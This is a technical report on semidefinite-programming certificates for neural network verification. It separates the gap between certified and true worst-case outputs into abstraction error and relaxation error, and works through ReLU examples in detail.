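# Abstraction error and relaxation error in quadratic-constraint certificates for neural networks

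## How quadratic constraints turn a network into a certificate

A quadratic-constraint certificate proves that an output of a neural network never exceeds a given number for any input in a specified set. A neural network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, which acts on one number at a time. These nonlinear steps make the worst case hard to compute. The certificate therefore replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities that relate each activation's input to its output. A semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, then derives an upper bound from those inequalities. This bound is always valid but usually larger than the true worst case. The excess has two sources. The inequalities may admit input-output pairs that the activation never produces (abstraction error), and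 the semidefinite program may not find the tightest bound that the inequalities imply (relaxation error).

### The verification problem

Take a feed-forward network with $\ell$ hidden layers, which computes

$$x^0=x,\qquad x^{k+1}=\phi(W^kx^k+b^k),\qquad f(x)=W^\ell x^\ell+b^\ell .$$

The matrices $W^k$ hold the weights, the vectors $b^k$ hold the biases, and $\phi$ applies the same activation function to every coordinate. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0,t)$. The input $x$ ranges over a box $l\le x\le u$. For a fixed vector $c$, the verification problem is to find the true worst case

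$$p^*=\max_{l\le x\le u}\ c^\top f(x).$$

Image classification is the usual example. The network returns one score per class, and the box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels of a given image by at most $\epsilon$. The vector $c$ subtracts the score of the correct class from the score of a wrong one. If $p^*$ is negative for every wrong class, the network classifies every image in the box correctly.

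Computing $p^*$ exactly is hard in the sense of complexity theory. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input of a ReLU network leads to an allowed output. They then showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer, a single output and a box of inputs. Their construction starts from a Boolean formula made of $m$ clauses with three literals each, and asks whether some assignment of true and false to its $n$ variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. Two neurons per variable compute

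$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x_i)+\max(0,x_i-\tfrac12),$$

which reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$ only at $x_i=0$ and $x_i=1$. One further neuron per clause subtracts 1 from the output when a true-false assignment leaves that clause false, and subtracts nothing when the clause holds. The output of this network of $2n+m$ neurons can therefore reach $n/2$ only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Anyone who could compute $p^*$ quickly for such networks could solve the Boolean problem quickly, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists.

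Narrow networks with one input are no easier to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer and a single input in $[0,1]$, deciding whether the output stays within $\pm\tfrac18$ is coNP-complete, as hard as showing that a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment. The problem is easier when the network has few neurons. Sälzer and Lange point out that fixing which ReLU neurons are active (positive input) and which are inactive makes the whole network linear, so a linear program can settle the rest. A network with $k$ ReLU neurons needs at most $2^k$ such programs, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time when $k$ is bounded by a constant.

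### Quadratic constraints

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) replace a network's activation functions with inequalities that those functions satisfy. The resulting problem is convex but no longer exact. Every signal in the real network obeys the inequalities, so any bound that holds for all signals obeying them also holds for the network.

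A quadratic constraint on an activation function $\phi$ is a symmetric matrix $Q$ such that

$$\begin{bmatrix}t\\ \phi(t)\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^\top Q\begin{bmatrix}t\\ \phi(t)\\ 1\end{bmatrix}\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every input } t .$$

The final 1 in the vector lets the inequality contain linear and constant terms as well as squares and products.

The standard example comes from the slope. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent all have slopes between 0 and 1, which means that the chord joining any two points of the graph has a slope $s$ in that range. A number $s$ lies between 0 and 1 exactly when $s(1-s)\ge0$. Putting in $s=(\phi(a)-\phi(b))/(a-b)$ and multiplying by $(a-b)^2$ gives

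$$\big(\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big)\big((a-b)-(\phi(a)-\phi(b))\big)\ge 0 ,$$

which is quadratic in the two inputs and the two outputs. For an activation with $\phi(0)=0$, setting $b=0$ leaves the simpler inequality $y(t-y)\ge0$ for the pair $t$, $y=\phi(t)$. Geometrically, $y$ lies between 0 and $t$, in the wedge (or sector) between a horizontal line and a line of slope 1. ReLU always sits on the edge of this wedge, and adding $y\ge0$ and $y\ge t$ cuts the edge down to the ReLU graph itself.

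The two-point version is useful because $a$ and $b$ may be inputs to different neurons, even in different layers, if both neurons use the same activation. Fazlyab and colleagues found that pairing neurons across layers tightened the bounds on multilayer networks, but pairing neurons within a layer made no visible difference. If all pairs are included, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons.

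Input bounds can also be written as quadratic constraints. The coordinate $x_j$ lies in $[l_j,u_j]$ exactly when $(x_j-l_j)(u_j-x_j)\ge0$, so one quadratic inequality per coordinate describes the input box with no loss. The claim to prove, $c^\top f(x)\le d$, is linear, so it is a quadratic inequality with zero quadratic part. The constraints that a certificate may use are its QC family, and the points that satisfy all of them form the described set. The constrained worst case, $p_Q$, is the largest value of the output quantity over that set.

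### One matrix inequality, and why it proves the bound

For one hidden layer, collect everything in a single vector $\xi=(x,y,1)$, where $y=\phi(W^0x+b^0)$ holds the outputs of the hidden neurons. The input constraints concern $(x,1)$, the activation constraints concern $(W^0x+b^0,\,y,\,1)$, and the claim concerns $(x,f(x),1)$. Each of these shorter vectors is a fixed matrix times $\xi$. Write them as $E_{\rm in}\xi$, $E_{\rm mid}\xi$ and $E_{\rm out}\xi$, and define

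$$M_{\rm in}(P)=E_{\rm in}^\top PE_{\rm in},\qquad M_{\rm mid}(Q)=E_{\rm mid}^\top QE_{\rm mid},\qquad M_{\rm out}(S)=E_{\rm out}^\top SE_{\rm out}.$$

Here $P$ is a weighted sum of box constraints, $Q$ is a weighted sum of activation constraints, and $S$ encodes the claim, so that $\xi^\top M_{\rm out}(S)\,\xi=2\,(c^\top f(x)-d)$. Every inequality carries a non-negative weight; an equation may carry a weight of either sign. The condition that Fazlyab and colleagues impose is

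$$M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(S)\preceq0,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The weights and the number $d$ all enter linearly. Finding the smallest $d$ for which suitable weights exist is therefore a semidefinite program, which they call DeepSDP, and its optimal value is the certified bound $d_Q$.

The proof that a feasible inequality implies the bound takes a few lines. Suppose that $P$, $Q$ and $d$ satisfy the matrix inequality. Choose any $x$ in the box, run the network to obtain $y$, and form $\xi=(x,y,1)$. Multiplying the inequality by $\xi^\top$ on the left and $\xi$ on the right gives

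$$\xi^\top M_{\rm in}(P)\,\xi+\xi^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\,\xi+\xi^\top M_{\rm out}(S)\,\xi\le0 .$$

The first term is non-negative because $x$ lies in the box. The middle term is non-negative because $y$ is the true output of the activation functions, which satisfy every constraint in $Q$. The last term must then be zero or negative, so $2(c^\top f(x)-d)\le0$, and hence $c^\top f(x)\le d$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, $p^*\le d$. The only fact about $y$ that this argument uses is that $y$ satisfies the quadratic constraints. The same $d$ therefore bounds every point of the described set, including points that no real network produces, which gives the ordering

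$$p^*\le p_Q\le d_Q .$$

For several layers, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the outputs of all the layers into $\xi$ and repeat the argument word for word.

A network with one neuron shows the pieces at work. Let $f(x)=\max(0,x)$ on the interval $[-1,1]$, where the true worst case is 1. Use the box constraint $1-x^2\ge0$ with weight 1 and the sector constraint $y(x-y)\ge0$ with weight 2, and claim $d=1$. In the order $(x,y,1)$, the three matrices add up to

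$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&-2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\1&-2&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The quadratic form of the result is $-(x-y)^2-(1-y)^2$, which is never positive, so the certificate is valid. Halving and rearranging turns it into an identity:

$$1-y=\tfrac12(1-x^2)+y(x-y)+\tfrac12(x-y)^2+\tfrac12(1-y)^2 .$$

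Every term on the right is non-negative at any allowed point, so $y\le1$. In this example the certified bound equals the true worst case, and there is no abstraction error or relaxation error.

The S-procedure proves that one quadratic inequality follows from others by writing it as a weighted sum of them plus a sum of squares. It comes from control theory. According to Derinkuyu and Pınar, Lure and Postnikov used it in 1944 without theoretical justification, and Yakubovich and his students supplied the theory in 1971. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) reviews the central result. If there is only one constraint and it holds strictly at some point, such a proof exists exactly when the implication is true. With several constraints, a true implication may have no such proof, and a neural network needs at least one constraint per input and one per neuron.

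### Lifting to a moment matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, approached the problem from the opposite side. They kept the maximisation and enlarged the set over which it runs. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, they wrote the ReLU and the box as quadratic constraints and obtained the quadratic program

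$$\max_{x,y}\ c^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\ge0,\quad y\ge Wx,\quad y_i^2=y_i(Wx)_i,\quad x_j^2\le(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j .$$

Here $c$ acts directly on the hidden outputs. The value of this program is $p_Q$ for their family of constraints. The products of variables make the program non-convex, so it remains as hard as the original problem.

Lifting replaces the products with new variables. Let $\xi=(x,y,1)$ and let $Z=\xi\xi^\top$, the table of all pairwise products of entries of $\xi$. Its last column contains $x$ and $y$, and its other entries include squares and products such as $x_jy_i$. Any quadratic expression $\xi^\top A\,\xi$ equals $\langle A,Z\rangle$, the sum of the entrywise products of $A$ and $Z$, which is linear in $Z$. The objective and all the constraints therefore become linear in $Z$, and the remaining difficulty is the requirement that $Z$ be the table of products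 of a single vector. A matrix has this form exactly when its bottom-right entry is 1, it has no negative eigenvalue (written $Z\succeq0$), and its rank is one. The rank condition is the only non-convex one, and Raghunathan and colleagues drop it. The result is a semidefinite program over a larger set, so its maximum is at least $p_Q$.

The one-neuron example shows what the larger set contains. The ReLU maps 1 to 1 and $-1$ to 0. Averaging the two tables of products for these input-output pairs gives

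$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}1&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ 0&\tfrac12&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix satisfies every lifted constraint, since the entry for $y^2$ equals the entry for $xy$ and the entry for $x^2$ is 1. Yet its last column pairs the input 0 with the output $\tfrac12$, and the ReLU of 0 is 0. $Z$ is called a moment matrix because, when it is an average over points, its entries are the first and second moments of a probability distribution over those points. Averaging over points of the described set does not loosen the bound, because the objective value of $Z$ is then the average of the values at those points and cannot exceed the largest of them. The bound becomes loose only when the best $Z$ satisfies all the linear constraints without being such an average.

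Raghunathan and colleagues also describe the relaxation geometrically. Any matrix $Z\succeq0$ is a table of dot products, so the program effectively replaces each scalar variable with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector $e$, and the value of a variable is the dot product of its vector with $e$. For a single neuron, the equation $y^2=xy$ makes the vector for $y$ perpendicular to the vector for $y-x$, which confines $y$ to a circle with the vector $x$ as its diameter. If $x$ points along $e$ or directly against it, the circle reaches at most $\max(0,x)$ in the direction of $e$, and the constraints $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$ rule out every smaller value, so only the correct output remains. If $x$ points in any other direction, the circle reaches further along $e$, and the relaxed neuron can return more than the ReLU would. In the averaged matrix above, $x$ is a unit vector perpendicular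 to $e$, and $y$ is half the sum of the two. Constraints that keep the entry for $x^2$ small tighten the bound by limiting how far $x$ can tilt away from $e$.

### Two programs, one value

DeepSDP searches for weights and the lifted program searches for a moment matrix, but for the same QC family they are two forms of one computation. Write the constraints as $\xi^\top A_i\xi\ge0$, counting an equation as two opposite inequalities, and write the objective as $\xi^\top C\xi$. Let $E$ be the matrix with a single 1 in the bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere. The two programs are

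$$\max_{Z\succeq0}\ \langle C,Z\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle A_i,Z\rangle\ge0,\ \ \langle E,Z\rangle=1,$$

$$\min_{d,\ \lambda\ge0}\ d\quad\text{subject to}\quad dE-C-\sum_i\lambda_iA_i\succeq0 .$$

The minimisation is the DeepSDP inequality with its sign reversed and a factor of 2 divided out. For any feasible $Z$ and any feasible pair $d,\lambda$,

$$d-\langle C,Z\rangle=\Big\langle dE-C-\sum_i\lambda_iA_i,\ Z\Big\rangle+\sum_i\lambda_i\langle A_i,Z\rangle\ \ge\ 0 .$$

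The first term on the right is non-negative because it is the inner product of two positive semidefinite matrices, and the constraints make the sum non-negative. Therefore, no lifted value exceeds any certified bound.

The lifted program and the weight program have the same optimal value under standard assumptions, which *On semidefinite descriptions for convex hulls of quadratic programs* (2024) describes as well known. The usual assumption, as stated in *On the tightness of SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (2019), is that the quadratic problem has a feasible point and that some choice of weights makes the combined quadratic part positive definite (all its eigenvalues are strictly positive). The second condition means that the weight program is strictly feasible.

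ReLU networks with a box of inputs always meet this condition. For one hidden layer, suppose each box constraint has weight $\tau$ and each constraint $y_i(t_i-y_i)\ge0$ has weight 1, where $t=Wx+b$ is the vector of neuron inputs. The quadratic part of $dE-C-\sum_i\lambda_iA_i$ is then $\tau\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-y^\top Wx$, which is positive definite when $\tau$ exceeds a quarter of the squared largest singular value of $W$. A large enough $d$ then makes the whole matrix positive definite, whatever the linear terms are. The same argument works for deeper networks if the constraint weights shrink quickly enough from each layer to the next. The lifted program is also feasible, because any actual input gives a feasible matrix $\xi\xi^\top$. The two programs therefore have the same value, $d_Q$.

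The S-procedure and dropping the rank condition therefore introduce the same loss, $d_Q-p_Q$. When DeepSDP and the lifted program of Raghunathan and colleagues return different bounds for the same network, the difference comes from the constraints they include or from numerical error in the solver.

### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Measuring either error requires the true worst case, and for ReLU networks of moderate size a mixed-integer program can supply it. Such a program has linear constraints and objective, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a neuron $y=\max(0,t)$ whose input satisfies $\underline t\le t\le\overline t$, with $\underline t<0<\overline t$, by one binary variable $a$:

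$$y\le t-\underline t(1-a),\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le\overline t\,a,\qquad y\ge0,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a=0$, the last two inequalities on $y$ force $y=0$. If $a=1$, the first two force $y=t$. The solver searches over the binary variables and solves a linear program at each step. This search is an organised way of trying every pattern of active and inactive neurons. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives a plain linear program that is faster to solve but no longer exact.

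A neuron whose input cannot change sign over the box acts as a fixed linear function and needs no binary variable. Solving time therefore depends far more on how many neurons can switch than on the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two handwritten-digit networks that each had 4,804 ReLU neurons but were trained differently. The average check took 3.5 seconds for the network in which about 121 neurons per test image could switch, and 136 seconds for the one in which about 546 could. On a network with 107,496 neurons, trained so that few of them switched, the method ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. On a network of 500 neurons, about 298 of which could switch, it averaged 312 seconds and left many images undecided at its 1,200-second limit.

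Random networks, which are not trained to be easy to verify, become hard to verify after very few layers. In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues on networks with ten inputs, the mixed-integer solver's average time rose from 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer to 26 seconds with two, and they report no exact values for three or more. The mixed-integer encoding also requires a piecewise linear activation, so it gives no exact answer for sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent networks.

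## Splitting the gap into abstraction error and relaxation error

A gap between the certified bound $d_Q$ and the true worst case $p^*$ can come from the description of the network or from the method of proof. The constrained worst case $p_Q$ lies between $d_Q$ and $p^*$, so it splits the gap into one part for each cause.

### Three values and two errors

Let $h(x,y)$ be the output quantity, a linear function of the input $x$ and the hidden-neuron outputs $y$. Write the QC family as inequalities $q_i(x,y)\ge0$. Let $G$ be the set of pairs $(x,y)$ that the network really produces from allowed inputs, and let $D_Q$ be the described set, on which every $q_i$ is non-negative. The three values are

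$$p^*=\max_{(x,y)\in G}h,\qquad p_Q=\max_{(x,y)\in D_Q}h,\qquad d_Q=\min\Big\{d:\ d-h=\sigma+\sum_i\lambda_iq_i,\ \lambda_i\ge0\Big\},$$

where $\sigma$ may be any sum of squares of linear expressions in $x$, $y$ and 1.

The ordering $p^*\le p_Q\le d_Q$ holds as before, because $G$ lies inside $D_Q$ and the sum $\sigma+\sum_i\lambda_iq_i$ is non-negative on $D_Q$. The two errors are the successive differences:

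$$\underbrace{p_Q-p^*}_{\text{abstraction error}}\ \ge0,\qquad \underbrace{d_Q-p_Q}_{\text{relaxation error}}\ \ge0,\qquad d_Q-p^*=(p_Q-p^*)+(d_Q-p_Q).$$

Abstraction error is zero exactly when some real signal attains the largest value of $h$ over the described set. Relaxation error is zero exactly when the S-procedure can prove $h\le d$ for values of $d$ arbitrarily close to $p_Q$. If the family describes the network exactly, then $p_Q=p^*$, the whole gap is relaxation error, and a mixed-integer solver is enough to measure it. Otherwise, measuring the relaxation error requires separately solving the non-convex quadratic program whose value is $p_Q$.

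The described set also depends on how the family describes the inputs. One quadratic constraint per coordinate captures a box exactly, but the constraints for other input sets can admit extra points. For a polytope, a region defined by several linear inequalities $H_i^\top x\le h_i$, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the inequalities in pairs and require $(H_i^\top x-h_i)(H_j^\top x-h_j)\ge0$. A point that violates all the inequalities also satisfies these constraints, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. For example, the quadrant $x_1\le0,\ x_2\le0$ becomes $x_1x_2\ge0$, which also admits the opposite quadrant. A bounded polytope with interior points has no such extra points, because a ray from one through the polytope's interior would never leave the polytope, which would make it unbounded.

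Using fewer weights can also loosen the input description. Replacing the $n$ constraints $1-x_j^2\ge0$ with their sum, $n-\|x\|^2\ge0$, enlarges the cube to the ball around it. The largest value of $x_1$ then grows from 1 to $\sqrt n$, while the largest value of $x_1+\dots+x_n$ stays at $n$. Any resulting loss is part of $p_Q-p^*$ and counts as abstraction error, even though the activation functions don't cause it.

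### Redundant constraints change only relaxation error

A constraint is redundant if every point of $D_Q$ already satisfies it. Adding it to the family does not change $D_Q$, so $p_Q$ stays the same, and $p^*$ does not depend on the family. The certified bound can only fall or stay the same, because every old proof remains valid with a weight of zero on the new constraint. Redundant constraints can therefore reduce relaxation error but not abstraction error, and no number of them can bring the certified bound below $p_Q$.

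Some redundant constraints have no effect. If the new constraint $q$ is a non-negatively weighted sum of the old ones plus a sum of squares, substituting that expression for $q$ turns any proof that uses $q$ into one that doesn't. A redundant constraint can therefore help only if the S-procedure cannot derive it from the existing ones. Even then, it may not improve a particular bound. Multiplying the inequalities of an $n$-dimensional box in pairs gives $2n^2-n$ quadratic constraints, $n$ of which already describe the box exactly. When Fazlyab and colleagues added the others, their bounds did not improve.

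Deleting redundant constraints can also cause very large relaxation error. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, deleted constraints one group at a time from a semidefinite program for ReLU networks. They used 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, and compared each bound with the exact minimum from a mixed-integer solver. One group consisted of squared copies of the network's linear equations. If $a^\top v=b$, then $(a^\top v)^2=b^2$, so deleting the squared copies admits no new vector $v$, but it produced relative errors between 63 and 40,000. Another group required the pairwise products of the program's non-negative variables to be non-negative, which is also automatically true. Deleting that group produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000. All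 of this loss is relaxation error, because the remaining constraints still describe the network exactly. With both groups in place, the program was often exact.

The rule also determines which error a proposed improvement addresses. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) observe that three constraints per neuron describe ReLU exactly. They attribute the remaining conservatism to treating neurons independently and to overly wide bounds on each neuron's input and output. They propose adding constraints that couple blocks of neurons and tightening the bounds for each neuron. The original constraints already admit only signals of the network, and every such signal satisfies the additions. Both additions are therefore redundant constraints, and any improvement they bring is a reduction in relaxation error.

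### Both errors depend on the specification

For a fixed network, input set and QC family, the errors still vary with the output quantity. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. So $p^*$ depends only on the convex hull of $G$, and $p_Q$ only on the convex hull of $D_Q$. The certified bound is also a maximum over a convex set. Call it $L_Q$: it contains the pairs $(x,y)$ that appear in the last column of the matrices that the lifted program allows. The three convex sets are nested,

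$$\operatorname{conv}G\ \subseteq\ \operatorname{conv}D_Q\ \subseteq\ L_Q ,$$

and the specification selects a direction in which to compare them. Abstraction error is the distance by which $\operatorname{conv}D_Q$ extends past $\operatorname{conv}G$ in that direction, measured in units of the output quantity. Relaxation error is the further distance to the edge of $L_Q$. Either distance can be zero in one direction and large in another. Doubling the output quantity doubles both errors, so a comparison between specifications needs a common scale.

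### One ReLU neuron

A single neuron is enough to produce every combination of the two errors. Let $y=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ in $[-1,3]$, and start with two constraints,

$$(x+1)(3-x)\ge0,\qquad y(x-y)\ge0 .$$

The box constraint is exact. The sector constraint places $y$ between 0 and $x$, so the described set consists of two triangles that meet at the origin. One has corners $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,3)$, and the other has corners $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The outputs below combine $y$ with $x$, and a network can compute them using a second neuron, $\max(0,x+1)$, which equals $x+1$ on the whole interval.

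Consider first the largest value of $x/4-y$. On the ReLU graph this quantity is $x/4$ for negative $x$ and $-3x/4$ for positive $x$, so $p^*=0$. Over the described set it reaches $\tfrac34$ at two corners, $(3,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, neither of which lies on the graph. Hence $p_Q=\tfrac34$. The semidefinite program proves only $\tfrac78$, by the identity

$$\tfrac78-\tfrac x4+y=\tfrac12\big(y-\tfrac x2+1\big)^2+\tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac12\,y(x-y).$$

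Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity, and every term on that side is non-negative over the described set.

No choice of weights gives a smaller bound. Over the two points with $x=\tfrac12(1\pm\sqrt{15})$ and $y=\tfrac x2-1$, the average of $x$ is $\tfrac12$ and the average of $x^2$ is 4. The box constraint equals $3+2x-x^2$, which averages to $3+1-4=0$, and the sector constraint equals $\tfrac{x^2}{4}-1$ on this line, which also averages to zero. Averaging both sides of any valid proof over the two points therefore makes the constraint terms vanish, whatever their weights. The sum of squares cannot be negative, and $x/4-y$ averages to $\tfrac78$, so $d\ge\tfrac78$ and $d_Q=\tfrac78$. (These averages are the entries of a moment matrix that attains the bound.) One point, roughly $(2.44,\,0.22)$, satisfies both constraints strictly, and the other, roughly $(-1.44,\,-1.72)$,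 violates both by the same amounts. Brown and colleagues identify this cancellation as the origin of the relaxation gap in ReLU programs, because the program can enforce a constraint on a sum of terms but not on each term separately.

The set $L_Q$ shows the same loss geometrically. Adding a quarter of the box constraint to the sector constraint cancels the $x^2$ term outside the square:

$$y(x-y)+\tfrac14(x+1)(3-x)=\tfrac14(3+2x)-\big(y-\tfrac x2\big)^2 .$$

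The sum is non-negative on and inside a parabola. Averaging over pairs of points as above shows that $L_Q$ is exactly the part of this region with $-1\le x\le3$. The parabola passes through the four corners $(-1,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,3)$ of the convex hull of the described set. Between these corners it extends past the hull's two sloping sides by at most $\tfrac18$ in the $y$ direction, reached at $x=\tfrac12$. Since $x/4-y$ is constant along the lower sloping side, its maximum over $L_Q$ is $\tfrac18$ larger than its maximum over the hull.

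Adding constraints to the family separates the two errors. Every point of the described set satisfies $y\ge(x-3)/4$, which is the lower sloping side itself. Adding this redundant constraint proves $x/4-y\le\tfrac34$ at once, so relaxation error falls to zero while the abstraction error of $\tfrac34$ remains. Adding $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$ instead makes the description exact, and both errors vanish, because

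$$0-\big(\tfrac x4-y\big)=\tfrac34\,y+\tfrac14\,(y-x).$$

An exact description of the ReLU graph does not always help. On the same interval, the objective $y-3x/4$ equals $-3x/4$ on the graph for negative $x$ and $x/4$ for positive $x$, so $p^*=\tfrac34$, attained at both ends of the interval. The maximum over the two triangles is also $\tfrac34$, so $p_Q=\tfrac34$ even without the constraints $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$. Replacing $y$ by $x-y$ leaves the sector constraint unchanged and turns $x/4-y$ into $y-3x/4$, so making this substitution in the earlier identity proves the bound $\tfrac78$.

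Adding $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$ does not change this bound, as the same two values of $x$ show when $y=\tfrac x2+1$. The box and sector constraints again average to zero, so the argument also holds if the family contains the equation $y(x-y)=0$. The average of $y$ is $\tfrac54$ and the average of $y-x$ is $\tfrac34$, so the new constraints contribute only nonnegative terms to the average. The output quantity averages to $\tfrac78$, so no proof from these constraints can give a smaller bound. The description is exact, yet the relaxation error is $\tfrac18$.

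The missing ingredient is the chord from $(-1,0)$ to $(3,3)$. ReLU is convex, so its graph stays below the chord:

$$y\le\tfrac34(x+1).$$

The constraint is redundant and directly gives $y-3x/4\le\tfrac34$, so adding it makes $d_Q=\tfrac34$ and closes the gap. Together with $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$, the chord encloses the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(3,3)$, which is the convex hull of the ReLU graph. A linear program that uses only this triangle gives the bound $\tfrac34$, which is better than the bound from the semidefinite program with the exact quadratic constraints. This also happens on larger networks. According to Brown and colleagues, Batten and co-authors added the chord to the semidefinite program in 2021 after observing that the program's bounds were sometimes looser than those of the triangle linear program.

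For $x/2-y$ with the original two constraints, the loss lies entirely in the description. The true worst case is 0, at $x=0$. The described set contains the corner $(3,0)$, where the value is $\tfrac32$, and the S-procedure proves that nothing in the set exceeds it:

$$\tfrac32-\tfrac x2+y=\tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac13\,y(x-y)+\tfrac13\Big(y+\tfrac{3-x}2\Big)^2+\tfrac1{24}(3-x)^2 .$$

The parabola and the convex hull of the described set share the corner $(3,0)$, so the parabola does not extend past the hull in this direction.

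A tighter description can even raise relaxation error. Suppose the objective is again $y-3x/4$ and the family consists of the box, $y\ge0$, $y\ge x$ and $y\le3$. The largest value over this described set is $\tfrac{15}4$, attained at $(-1,3)$. The upper bound follows from adding $3-y\ge0$ with weight 1 and $x+1\ge0$ with weight $\tfrac34$. (The box constraint implies $x+1\ge0$, since $x+1=\tfrac14(x+1)^2+\tfrac14(x+1)(3-x)$.) Abstraction error is 3 and relaxation error is 0. Adding the sector constraint cuts the abstraction error to 0 and the certified bound to $\tfrac78$, but raises the relaxation error from 0 to $\tfrac18$. A small relaxation error is therefore a sign of a good certificate only if the abstraction error is known to be small too.

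| Output quantity | QC family | $p^*$ | $p_Q$ | $d_Q$ | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/4-y$ | box, sector | 0 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| $x/4-y$ | box, sector, $y\ge(x-3)/4$ | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| $x/4-y$ | box, sector, $y\ge0$, $y\ge x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y-3x/4$ | box, $y\ge0$, $y\ge x$, $y\le3$ | 3/4 | 15/4 | 15/4 | 3 | 0 |
| $y-3x/4$ | box, sector, $y\ge0$, $y\ge x$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
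| $y-3x/4$ | the same, with the chord | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $x/2-y$ | box, sector | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 |

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the semidefinite certificate is generally exact for one hidden layer. This does not conflict with the relaxation error of $\tfrac18$ with an exact description, because the result addresses a least-squares version of the search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. The proof does not cover every linear output quantity over a box.

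### How the literature names the two losses

Brown and colleagues come closest to making this distinction. They write that the accuracy of a semidefinite formulation depends on how faithfully it represents the network's computation and on the relaxation of intractable constraints. Unfaithful representation corresponds to abstraction error, and relaxing the constraints corresponds to relaxation error, but they do not measure the two separately. Their "relaxation gap" is the difference between the optimal values of the exact and relaxed problems, which is $d_Q-p^*$ in this report's notation.

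They do sort the constraints into two kinds, but their division differs from the redundancy rule. "Verification-defining" constraints are the ones needed in their exact convex reformulation, a completely positive program. "Strengthening" constraints, such as the chord and the bounds on each neuron, leave that program unchanged but may tighten its semidefinite relaxation. Strengthening constraints are redundant in the sense used here, but so are some verification-defining constraints, including the squared copies of the network's equations, because the original quadratic problem in $x$ and $y$ does not need them.

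Fazlyab and colleagues carry out the two steps separately but call any looseness in the result "conservatism", whether it comes from a loose sector for the hyperbolic tangent or from a missing constraint between two ReLU neurons.

Work that starts from an exact quadratic model of ReLU has less need for the distinction. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses such a model, as Raghunathan and colleagues do, so all the loss comes from dropping the rank condition on the lifted matrix. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, likewise measure every relaxation against the optimal value of the exact quadratic program. Their gaps are relaxation errors, because $p_Q$ and $p^*$ coincide. They speed up a semidefinite program by searching over low-rank matrices, which makes the search non-convex. They also use "certificate"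 in a different sense, to mean a proof that this search has found the program's global optimum. Without that proof, a local optimum does not yield a valid bound on the network.

The most confusing clash in terminology comes from papers on linear bounds. These methods enclose each activation function between straight lines and pass the lines through the network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) defines "relaxation error" as the area between the linear bounds and the exact ReLU function, but elsewhere calls the same looseness "abstraction error". Only "abstraction error" fits the terminology used here, because the lines describe the activation and the area consists of points that the activation never produces. A linear program over such a description has no relaxation error, because whenever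 a consistent set of linear inequalities implies another linear inequality, linear programming duality gives a proof that uses only non-negative weights.

Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two copies of the neuron from the example, both equal to $\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,3]$. The true maximum of $y_1-y_2$ is 0. The triangle description treats the copies separately and allows $y_1=\tfrac34$ and $y_2=0$ at $x=0$, so the linear program returns $\tfrac34$. This loss would be called relaxation error in a paper on linear bounds, but here it is abstraction error, and the exact quadratic constraints on both neurons remove it by forcing $y_1=y_2$.

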